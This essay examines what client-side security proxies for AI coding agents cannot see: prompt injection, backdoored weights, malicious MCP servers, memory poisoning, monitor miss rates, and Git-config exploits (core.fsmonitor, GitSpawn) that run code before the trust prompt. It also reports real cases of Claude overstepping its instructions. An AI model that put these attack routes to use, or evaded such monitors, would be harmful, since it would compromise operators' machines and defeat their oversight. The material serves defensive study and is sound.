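# What client-side security proxies for AI agents cannot cover: attacks before the session, on model weights and on the operator

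## Agents, tools and the place of the proxy

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an AI agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A language model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the job is complete. A tool is anything that the software can call on the model's behalf, such as a command line, a file editor or an email account. Tools make agents useful, but they are also a security problem because a model with access to a command line can run harmful commands.

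One defence is a client-side security proxy, a program on the user's side that sits between the agent and its tools and allows, changes or blocks each request for an action. *We built the security layer MCP always needed*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, announces a typical one, a wrapper that relays every message between an AI application and a tool server and can check each message on the way. Such a program can act only on what passes through it while it is running. Much of what affects an agent's safety happens elsewhere or earlier, and following a single request from start to finish is the easiest way to see where.

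### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The operator (the person who starts the agent and approves its actions) types a one-line request to add an architecture diagram to the project's README.

The model receives far more than that line. Codex is a harness, the ordinary software that builds a model's input, starts tools and carries out the model's calls. It adds text before the operator's request: standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, further instructions it gathers from several sources, and the name of the current folder. This text and the request make up the context, which Codex sends over the network to the server where the model runs.

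The model can now reply with either a message to the operator, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In Bolin's example, the first reply calls the command-line tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of the file. The call is text, so the command does not run on the operator's machine until a program acts on the call.

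In this interval, the proxy reads the call and allows, alters or refuses it, using fixed rules, a second model's judgement or both. If the call goes ahead, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The model responds with another call or a closing message. Bolin notes that one turn could involve hundreds of calls.

Most of what agents do is routine. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, uses the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Even this small job requires running the project's code twice and reading whatever text its files contain, so a proxy that blocked either activity outright would make the agent useless.

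*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that manage server clusters, identifies three features that make the agent loop hard to secure. Tool results re-enter the context, so data from one tool can steer the choice of the next. The model selects tools and arguments as it goes, so nobody can list its actions in advance. Many agents now also carry memory from one session to the next (a session is one run of the agent, from launching the harness to closing it), so an instruction that an attacker plants once can persist.

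### Who controls which part

The operator chooses which folder the agent works in, what permissions it has, and which actions go ahead when the harness asks for approval. These choices are the least technical part of the system and perhaps the most important. The harness maker decides how the context is put together and which calls need approval. The model provider trains the model and so sets its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The provider usually runs the model too, and with Codex, the provider's server adds its own system message to the prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI are each both harness maker and model provider, but an operator can combine one company's harness with another's model.

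Tool authors write both the code that runs when a call arrives and the description of the tool's purpose that goes into the model's context. Other people write the files, web pages and messages that the agent reads. They may be colleagues, open-source contributors or strangers, and the operator has no agreement with most of them.

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility and recommends guidance that fits the layers each party directly controls. Whoever installs a proxy controls few of those layers. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), which tests checks on tool calls, describes a defender who can insert any logic between a proposed call and its execution but cannot alter the model's weights or the content that the agent retrieves. Any team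 that rents a hosted model has the same limits.

### Connections, settings and memory

Agents commonly reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI applications to other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP developer kits a month. A program that offers tools over MCP is called an MCP server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the agent application, and each server receives only the information it needs.

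An MCP server can be local or remote. A local server is a program on the operator's machine that the agent application launches as a subprocess, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. A remote server runs on somebody else's computers. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives the example of a server hosted by Sentry, an error-tracking company. The difference matters to a proxy because it can inspect the message sent to a remote server but cannot see what the server does with it, while a local server runs code as soon as it launches, even if the model never calls it.

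Hooks are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as when a session starts or just before a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks guide*, a hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments and can block the call, so a hook is one natural place to attach a proxy. But the harness runs any configured hook, whoever wrote it, and one place Claude Code looks for hooks is a settings file inside the project folder.

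A project can bring its own configuration. Some of it is plain text for the model to read, in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and some of it changes what the harness does. Google's *Trusted Folders*, part of the manual for its Gemini CLI agent, lists what a folder may contain: custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills (packaged instructions for a kind of work) and settings that override the user's own. Harnesses therefore show a trust prompt when a project is opened, a question about whether its files may be trusted. According to Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code holds back some of the project's content until the operator accepts, which suggests that it does not hold back all of it.

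Stored memory works in a similar way, except that the agent writes it. Claude Code keeps notes for each project and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index at the start of every session. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on false information in its memory long after the original source has disappeared.

Prompt injection connects most of these parts. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the operator had given them. For example, a stranger's email might contain hidden text that tells an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them. The attack works because the model receives the operator's request and the stranger's email as one body of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that filters and special training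 only overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently has none.

A carefully engineered harness could still keep some trusted and untrusted data apart, but current products do little of this. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source personal agents and found that all four put both kinds of data into a single context. An injection can also reach the model without a tool call. Trail of Bits describes malicious servers that hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads as soon as the agent connects.

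### Four stages, and the one with a proxy in it

Put in order of time, the life of an agent has four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who shapes it | Does the proxy act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | A provider trains the model and delivers it, as a hosted service or as a file of weights | Model provider; authors of the training data | No |
| 2. Installation | The operator installs the harness and tools and obtains a project | Harness maker, tool authors, project contributors, operator | No |
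| 3. Start | The harness reads settings, loads instructions and memory, launches local servers and runs start-up hooks | Whoever wrote those files; the operator, through the trust prompt | No |
| 4. Tool calls | The model emits calls, and the harness or a server carries them out | Model, tools, authors of the content the agent reads, operator | Yes |

Some products act before any tool is called. The Trail of Bits wrapper, for example, withholds a new server's tool descriptions when the connection opens, until the user has reviewed them. But it is still filtering messages, because it can only get those descriptions by connecting to a running server.

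The table shows three gaps, and the most obvious is timing. Anything in stages two and three runs before the proxy has a call to inspect. Datadog Security Labs, for example, observed project code running in Claude Code after the operator had trusted the folder but before the first prompt. One session can also affect the start of a later one. A note that the agent writes to memory during a tool call on Monday is loaded at start-up on Thursday, and it may have looked ordinary when it was written.

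The proxy also has no access to the model's weights. Someone who can influence training or replace the weights file can install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The proxy can still stop a call from a corrupted model if the call looks harmful, because a command that deletes a database is the same command whatever caused it. But the proxy can't find the cause, or recognise harm that takes the form of a plausible wrong answer or a subtle flaw in otherwise working code.

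The remaining gap is the operator, the person who gives the orders. The operator writes or accepts the proxy's rules and answers its prompts for approval before particular actions. An attacker who deceives the operator gets a genuine approval, which the proxy has no grounds to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum treats as an open question whether approval steps that users click through without reading create only the illusion of oversight. Unlike the other two gaps, this one has no fixed place on the timeline, because the operator makes decisions at every stage after the first.

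Chu (2026) makes this argument more formally in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. The survey divides an agent into seven layers and attacks into four timescales, from a single model call up to payloads that lie dormant in the weights. It then states a theorem that a control at one layer has zero power to detect an attack localized at another. This nearly follows from the definitions, since the survey defines its layers to have separate trust boundaries. The theorem also covers only localized attacks, and many real attacks cross layers, as the corrupted model does when it finally emits a tool call.

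In the survey's 116 papers, Chu found no published defence for seven of the 28 combinations of layer and timescale, and documented attacks in three of those seven. Chu sorted the papers alone and left out most vendor and conference-talk material, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Companies may also have unpublished defences.

### Threat models and what they leave out

By the customs of security engineering, a proxy may leave these gaps so long as its makers are open about them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the practice to four questions about what the system is, how it could fail, how its makers will respond, and whether that response is adequate. The written result is a threat model. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which sets rules for people who write internet standards, defines a threat model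 as a description of the capabilities that an attacker is assumed to have.

"Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations" gives a threat model two purposes, which are to identify the threats that matter to the designers and to rule others out of scope. It requires each standard to state "which attacks are out of scope (and why!)". Nearly every system is vulnerable to an attacker with enough determination and resources, so a claim of protection means little unless it specifies the attacker. The internet's own threat model assumes that an attacker controls almost everything on the network between two computers but has not compromised the computers themselves. An encrypted connection doesn't protect someone from spyware on their laptop, and that isn't considered a flaw in the encryption.

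*ToolGuardian* (2026) and *AgentTrust* (2026), two research systems that check tool calls, set similar limits on their scope. Both exclude tampering with the model, and AgentTrust also excludes an attacker who already controls the software that the agent runs in. These exclusions are reasonable. A program that inspects tool calls is not suited to examining a model's weights.

But excluding a threat from scope does not protect anyone from it. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, stresses that a scoping decision is not a response to a threat. It asks authors to record the responsibilities they leave to others and to consider what threat appears if each assumption fails. An operator who takes a model, a harness and a proxy from three different makers inherits three sets of assumptions, which may not fit together. For example, the harness loads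 a settings file in a downloaded project because the operator accepted the trust prompt. The proxy's threat model assumes that nobody has tampered with the harness, and the operator may well have accepted the prompt because they believed the proxy would catch anything bad.

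## How the proxy checks a tool call, and what its position implies

An agent tidying up a web project might propose the command `rm -rf ./node_modules`, which deletes a folder of downloaded libraries that are easy to download again. The nearly identical command `rm -rf /` tries to delete everything on the machine. *AgentTrust* includes this pair in its test set so that a system can't score well just by looking for alarming words. A proxy has to tell the two apart quickly from the text of the call, because an agent may make hundreds of calls in a single turn.

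### From interception to log

To check a tool call, the proxy must first intercept it. A wrapper does this by taking a tool server's place in the agent application's settings, so that the application connects to the wrapper, which connects to the real server. A check built into the harness doesn't need this setup, because the harness already carries out the calls.

The proxy then parses the call into parts that rules can refer to. AgentTrust's record of a call has seven fields, including the tool's name, its parameters, the raw text and one of eleven types of action, such as deleting a file or making a network request. Commands need extra work because the same command can be written in many ways. An attacker could split `rm` across quotation marks or store it in a variable, and the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) would put it back together. AgentTrust rewrites commands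 in nine ways to undo such disguises, without running them, and checks every version. On a test set of 630 scenarios, about 95 of which involved disguised commands, switching the rewriting off raised the miss rate from 6.4% to 15.7%.

Next come the rules. A simplified rule against mass deletion might look like this:

```
applies to:  command-line calls
match:       forced deletion of a folder and its contents
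except:      folders inside the current project
verdict:     block
```

Both commands match the second line. The proxy allows `rm -rf ./node_modules` because the exception covers it, and blocks `rm -rf /` because the exception doesn't. The proxy must resolve the full path before it applies the exception, since a path that begins inside the project can lead out of it.

Real proxies have many rules and differ in how they resolve conflicts among them. AgentTrust has 170 rules and applies the strictest verdict among those that match. mcpwall, an open-source proxy for MCP servers, checks its rules from top to bottom and stops at the first match (Dom, its developer, in *What mcpwall Does and Doesn't Protect Against*). A broad "allow" rule therefore overrides any later "block" rule that covers the same calls.

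AgentTrust allows calls that match no rule unless the operator changes the default. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, an influential 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, recommends the opposite. Under its principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, so it also refuses in cases nobody thought of. But nobody can list in advance every command a coding agent might legitimately need, and a proxy that refused all unlisted commands would constantly interrupt the work.

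For unclear calls, the proxy can ask a language model. AgentTrust's optional judge rates a call on data exposure, impact on the system, risk to credentials, whether it exceeds the task and how easily someone could undo it. In one test on 300 scenarios, the open model DeepSeek-V3 judged every call that the rules had not blocked. The miss rate fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but the share of harmless calls flagged or blocked rose from 2.3% to 9.0%, and the median check time rose from under two milliseconds to about 1.5 seconds. Many of the false alarms were reasonable caution, given that the judge had no information about the organisation's own practices, such as which servers were only for testing.

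The proxy can also refer a call to a person. AgentTrust does this when its judge doesn't answer or its own code crashes, so that a fault doesn't let the call through unchecked. If the proxy refuses a call, it tells the agent, ideally with a reason, and the agent can try another approach. AgentTrust suggests safer versions of some commands, such as one that sets file permissions without letting everyone change the file.

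An allowed call goes on to the tool, and the proxy may inspect the tool's reply, though version 0.1 of mcpwall only records it. Checking replies can protect the model from hidden instructions, but it can't reverse what the tool has already done. Finally, the proxy writes its decision to a log. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system that stores a digital fingerprint of each log entry in the next one, so any entry that is later changed no longer matches its fingerprint.

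### Four designs and their error rates

Trail of Bits built its wrapper, mcp-context-protector, mainly to control the text that reaches the model from a server. After the user reviews a new server, the wrapper stores a copy of the server's instructions and tool descriptions. If a tool's description later changes, the wrapper blocks that tool until the user reviews it again. If the server's instructions change, it blocks the whole server. Users can also connect a classifier that scans replies for prompt injection and quarantines suspicious ones.

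The wrapper works with any MCP application and any server, without changes to either. But it has no access to the full conversation between the operator and the agent, so it can't judge whether an action fits what the operator asked for. Trail of Bits acknowledges this and warns that users whose servers change often may tire of reviewing them. Its announcement gives no error rates.

*ToolGuardian* starts earlier, by vetting tools before the agent may use them. It gathers evidence from a tool's description, from the requests the tool makes to the operating system, from its behaviour in a mock environment and, where available, from its source code. It then applies logical rules to this evidence to decide whether to accept the tool. A simple example rule in the paper rejects any tool that can both run commands and use the network.

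ToolGuardian checks each tool call against the current task and earlier calls. For example, a database tool and a GitHub tool may each be acceptable, but ToolGuardian stops the agent from reading database records and then sending them out through the GitHub tool.

The test of the vetting stage used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. The malicious tools kept the descriptions of real open-source tools but hid harmful behaviour. Without source code, ToolGuardian's logical rules rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones, although they restricted all eight harmless tools. With source code, the rules caught a seventh malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones that had powerful, legitimate functions. ToolGuardian also judged all 20 runtime scenarios correctly, but the paper acknowledges that this is weak evidence because the same team designed the scenarios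 and the rules together.

Claude Code's auto mode does the same job as a separate proxy, but its check runs inside the harness. Anthropic, its maker, has published more measurements, and describes the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Calls that only read or search run immediately, as do edits to files in the project folder, which the operator can review through version control. Most other calls go to a classifier, which is itself a language model.

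The classifier receives the operator's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent could use them to get a bad action approved, and the tool output because attackers hide their instructions there. A separate filter scans tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the output looks like an injection.

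The classifier's quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Together they block 0.4% of harmless calls, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone, but the second stage also allows some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

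In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the operator had agreed to. An operator who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode passes the decision to the operator. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends instead.

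Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

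Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This roughly fits the other figures, since half of 12% plus 2% of the remaining 88% is just under 8%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. But Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

| System and test | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged or blocked |
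|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, rules only, 300 scenarios | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| AgentTrust, rules and model judge, same scenarios | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| ToolGuardian, vetting without source code, 16 tools | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 rejected |
| ToolGuardian, vetting with source code, 16 tools | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 rejected |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | 0.4% (on 10,000 real calls) |
| Auto mode, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Same |
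| Auto mode, Apollo's attacks, after strengthening | 7% | Not published |

Readers can't use the table to rank the systems, because the tests differ in difficulty and the systems' makers ran most of the tests themselves. For example, AgentTrust's developer wrote the rules and also wrote and labelled the 300 scenarios.

A guard's results also depend on the model it protects. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with auto mode on. However, auto mode had almost nothing to stop, because only about one in a thousand attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no guard.

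The results for OpenAI's Codex show more about what a guard can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automatic review on, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI had already released a newer version of the reviewer when Anthropic published these results. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, partly because it had caught many more dangerous commands than human testers did.

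### The reference monitor test

For more than 50 years, security engineers have had a standard for judging a component in the proxy's position. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Operating systems of the time offered some protection against accidents, but a hostile user who could write programs could alter the software that kept users apart.

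The solution was a reference monitor, a checker that stands between users and everything they might want to reach. It must run on every access, be impossible to tamper with, and be small enough for people to verify that it works. Saltzer and Schroeder's paper lists the first condition as a design principle called complete mediation.

Proxies don't check every tool call. An MCP wrapper handles only the servers connected through it, so commands the harness runs with its built-in tools never reach the wrapper. mcpwall doesn't yet support remote servers. Auto mode skips its classifier for reads and for edits within the project.

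More importantly, none of these checks follows a program once it has started. A call to run a project's tests is one short command, but it can start many processes, each of which can open files and network connections without another tool call. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that checks on a tool's parameters don't constrain what the tool's child processes do.

Complete coverage is difficult even for a developer who controls the whole operating system. Son built an operating system with the checker in its kernel, the privileged core that programs must go through to use the machine. Son then listed 59 routes by which an agent could reach the system and found that the checker covered 43. Ten of the others needed no check because they only returned basic information or touched nothing sensitive. The remaining six, which included functions for fetching data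 and sending messages, reached real resources without a check. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the checker covered every route, but Son withdrew that claim.

According to Son, many guards are also open to tampering because they are libraries that run in the same process as the agent's code. That code can skip the check, replace it or change the verdict. AgentTrust runs this way, and its developer acknowledges that a malicious runtime could fail to call it. Zou and colleagues quote Microsoft's description of its Agent Governance Toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

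A wrapper that runs as a separate process is harder to interfere with. But it usually runs under the operator's account, like the agent's command line, so a program that can edit the operator's files may be able to edit the proxy's rules. Auto mode has a rule against an agent changing its own permission settings, which works as long as the classifier recognises the attempt. All of these bypasses need code running on the machine, not just text from the model. A proxy is therefore fairly safe from tampering until a harmful program gets past it or starts before it.

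Whether people can verify a proxy depends on how it makes decisions. AgentTrust has about 5,000 lines of core code, which a careful reviewer could read, and ToolGuardian can trace each decision to particular rules. But nobody can read a language model's weights to confirm that it works, so its makers can only measure how often it makes mistakes.

This would matter less if rules caught most dangerous calls on their own, but Son's results suggest that they may not. In a test with 37 dangerous calls, Son's full system missed seven, but it missed 27 without its language-model check. AgentTrust's rules did much better on their own, though on scenarios that its developer had written. On this evidence, a proxy that people can fully verify will probably catch fewer dangerous calls.

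Plenty of useful security software, including proxies, falls short of a reference monitor. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that some of the principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs, had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Because a proxy falls short of a reference monitor, an operator shouldn't rely on it as the only barrier.

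### Harm that does not show in the call

Even perfect inspection of a tool call doesn't reveal what the tool will do with it. In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this gap by adding malicious code covering 29 kinds of attack to real MCP servers, while leaving the tools' names, descriptions and normal results unchanged. In one case, a user asks for the time in Kolkata, and the tool returns the right answer but also requests another network device's configuration in the background.

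Yuan and colleagues then compared detection methods by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.05 and 0.03 when given only each tool's inputs and outputs, which a proxy can also inspect. Three scanners that examine servers without running them scored between 0.03 and 0.17. ShieldNet, a small model the team trained on the tools' network traffic, scored 0.998, with false alarms on 2.2% of harmless tools.

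The comparison probably makes ShieldNet look better than it is. Yuan and colleagues chose only attacks that show up in network traffic, and they note that ShieldNet can't detect purely local harm, such as deleting files. They also made every malicious tool send a small extra signal to confirm that the attack had run. An example trace in the paper contains one of these signals, so the model may have learned, in part, to recognise them.

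Neither problem accounts for the poor results of the methods that looked only at inputs and outputs. A better judge wouldn't have helped them much, because the material they received didn't contain the evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder call the missing protection confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data. Confinement requires control over the program itself, which checking its messages doesn't provide.

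Actions that the rules permit can also cause harm. AgentTrust allowed a command that uploads whatever another program passes to it, which could be a harmless report or a customer database. It also allowed a command that installs a malicious package with a name similar to a popular one, because nothing in the command shows that the package is fake. And when an agent writes a subtle security flaw into a project file, auto mode allows the edit without sending it to the classifier. Version control records the change, but someone still has to read it and spot the flaw.

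Sequences of calls are even harder to check, because each step may be harmless on its own. AgentTrust looks for seven patterns, such as reading a secret file, encoding it and sending it out. How well this works is still unknown, because its test scenarios examine one call at a time and switching the feature off did not change the results. ToolGuardian's tests did include sequences. Without its rules about combinations, a version written in ordinary code let through four harmful sequences that it had previously blocked.

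### What the makers exclude, and the case for a narrow control

Most of these gaps are listed in the systems' own descriptions. ToolGuardian excludes tampering with the model's weights and attacks on the software that serves the model, the operating system's kernel, hardware and ToolGuardian's own enforcement code. AgentTrust also excludes direct attacks on the operating system's sandbox. Dom's list of what mcpwall does not cover includes encoded commands, tool descriptions that change after the user has come to trust a server, and prompt injection itself, although mcpwall may still catch a dangerous call that results from an injection.

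Son has a particular reason to exclude a maliciously trained model. Governed MCP uses the same loaded model to run the agent and to judge its calls, so a corrupted model would be judging its own calls. Anthropic's auto mode has a wider scope, since its classifier is also meant to block dangerous actions caused by a misaligned model, one pursuing its own goals. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

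Despite these criticisms, a narrow, reliable control is better than a broad, vague one, because operators can plan around a known gap, and a guard that flags everything soon gets in the way. AgentTrust reports a test of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a chatbot moderation system, adapted to judge tool calls. It caught all the harmful calls but also flagged or blocked 96.2% of the harmless ones. The comparison is a little unfair because NeMo Guardrails was built for a different purpose, but developers would still switch off a guard that interfered with so many harmless calls.

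A narrow control also has to be reliable within its scope. In the same tests, a list of 50 hand-written patterns never raised a false alarm but missed 88.4% of the harmful calls. A proxy is most reliable when the call itself contains the relevant facts, such as whether a command names the folder that holds the operator's login keys or whether code is going to a public repository.

Anthropic has moved in this direction by adding actions that auto mode is designed never to approve, such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation. An operator who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier still has to recognise these actions, but it no longer has to decide whether the operator agreed to them. Misjudging that was its most common mistake.

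The reply also assumes that operators know what the proxy doesn't cover and use other protections there. Dom tells mcpwall's users to scan a server's tool descriptions before using it, run the proxy during use, and keep the server in a container to limit the damage if it turns out to be malicious.

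## Code that runs before the first tool call

A container limits what a malicious server can do only if the operator sets it up before the server starts. In a coding agent, a server can start as soon as someone opens a project, and other programs chosen by the project's authors can start even sooner. Both can happen before the operator types a request.

### From launch to first message

Most of the published cases involve command-line coding agents, which people launch from inside a project's folder. A harness that took no precautions would start up in roughly this order:

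| Step | What the harness does | How a project can get its own code to run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the project's settings | A setting can name a script for the harness to run, such as one that fetches a login key |
| 2 | Applies environment variables from those settings | A variable can change which program runs under a familiar name |
| 3 | Asks Git about the state of the project | The project's Git settings can name a command for Git to run |
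| 4 | Starts local MCP servers | The project can define any program as a server |
| 5 | Runs start-up hooks | A hook is itself a command |
| 6 | Shows the trust prompt | |
| 7 | Accepts the operator's first message | The model can now make tool calls |

Environment variables are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Most software projects use Git for version control, and a harness queries Git to tell the model which files have changed recently.

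Real products try to show the trust prompt much earlier than step six. Many of their security fixes have moved other steps after the prompt, often because a researcher found one that still ran before it. The order varies between products and between versions of the same product.

Nobody has asked the model for anything during the first six steps, so the proxy has no call to inspect. The harness starts Git or a server during normal start-up, without an approval prompt. Some sandboxes don't stop the attack either. OpenAI says that with one such flaw in Codex, the attacker's code ran outside the sandbox that Codex uses for commands. CERT.hr, Croatia's national computer emergency team, republished OpenAI's description as *CVE-2026-19592* (2026).

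Even a proxy that could inspect these commands would probably allow them. A typical command is `git status`, which lists changed files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs `git status` without asking for permission even in manual mode, where it asks about most other commands. The harmful instruction is in the project's Git settings, so the command looks the same in a safe project and a dangerous one.

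Code that starts this way has the operator's full privileges. It can read login keys and source code from other projects and send them to an attacker. It may also be able to weaken the proxy's rules before the first tool call arrives.

### Before anyone has agreed

Some of the earliest detailed findings come from researchers at the security company Check Point. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws in Claude Code that they reported to Anthropic during 2025. Attackers could exploit all three through `.claude/settings.json`, a project file that any contributor can change.

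The first flaw involved a start-up hook from the project, which ran as soon as the researchers accepted the trust prompt. The prompt's wording had led them to expect another question first. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a more explicit warning.

The second flaw is listed as CVE-2025-59536 in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. A project can define MCP servers in a file called `.mcp.json`, and two settings allowed it to approve its own servers. Claude Code then started them at launch, before the user answered the trust prompt. In their demonstration, the researchers defined the computer's calculator as a server, and it opened on top of the unanswered prompt. Anthropic fixed the flaw 19 days after the report by making servers wait for the user's approval.

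The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's API key without running any code on the user's machine. A project could set an environment variable that controlled where Claude Code sent its requests to the model. Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the prompt, and every request included the key. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that an attacker with the key could read and change files that the user's whole team had stored with Anthropic. Since December 2025, Claude Code has held back all such requests until the user accepts the prompt.

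Codex had a similar problem. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), versions up to 0.23.0 loaded a project's settings and ran commands from them without asking. Codex now loads these settings only after the user has trusted the project, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Even then, it ignores some of them, including the model provider's address, which OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists. Ignoring that address prevents the kind of attack that exposed API keys in Claude Code.

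Even if a harness holds back its own settings, Git's settings still apply. Git has a performance setting called `core.fsmonitor`, whose value is a command that reports which files have changed, so that Git doesn't have to examine every file. Git reads this setting from `.git/config`, inside the project folder, so whoever prepared the folder can choose a command that Git will run during routine operations such as `git status`.

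In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, a report for the code-security company Sonar, Nizry found that Claude Code ran `git status` before showing the trust prompt. Version 2.0.34 stopped doing so, but Nizry noticed that it still ran five other Git commands before the prompt. The obvious attacks on those commands failed. One depended on a setting that takes effect only when Git is connected to a terminal, and here Git wasn't.

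Nizry eventually combined two Git settings, one that makes Git check the signatures on past changes and one that names the program that checks them. Git then ran the attacker's program instead of the signature checker. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.0.71 in December 2025, along with two ways for Claude Code's own settings to run commands before the prompt.

### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight findings in seven coding agents. All eight used Git settings from the project, mostly `core.fsmonitor`. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the attacker's command ran before the user accepted the trust prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent. In Qwen Code it ran before the user logged in, and in Grok Build it ran at the first keystroke.

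GitSpawn works only if a project folder arrives with the attacker's `.git/config` intact, for example in a zip file, on a USB stick or through a shared drive. Downloading a project with `git clone`, the most common way to get open-source code, prevents the attack because Git creates a new `.git/config` on the user's machine instead of copying the attacker's. The attack can still arrive in a client's archive or a job applicant's coding exercise, which people often ask an agent to explain because the code is unfamiliar.

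The vendors' responses varied widely, and *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), an analysis on a software developer's blog, describes them in detail.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at start-up | Closed as a duplicate report | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 |
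| Codex | Published three CVEs | Fixed in 0.131.0 (command-line version) |
| Cursor CLI | Closed as a duplicate report | Fixed |
| Goose | Acknowledged | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Qwen Code | Accepted | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | Closed as a duplicate of a report already classed as "informative" | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | No assessment after six contacts | Open in 0.21.0 |

These problems with Git were already known. Security researcher Justin Steven had described the abuse of `core.fsmonitor` in 2022, and Microsoft had fixed the same problem in its code editor, Visual Studio Code, in 2021. Vendors closed five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates, so other people had found most of these flaws independently. Heaton found no report of anyone using them in a real attack.

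Claude Code's fix did not last either. Anthropic stopped the early `git status` in November 2025, but Manifold found that it had returned in version 2.1.193 the following June. Anthropic fixed it again within days. When paddo tested version 2.1.259 with a harmless command in the setting, the command did not run. The cloud review command has a separate weakness in a Git setting that Manifold has not disclosed, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a later version fixed it.

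OpenAI's three CVEs cover different attack routes through Git: `core.fsmonitor`, a setting that tells Git where to find its hooks, and filters that change a file's contents as Git processes it. A contestant at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, found the filter vulnerability. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) dates the report to 2 June, three months before GitSpawn.

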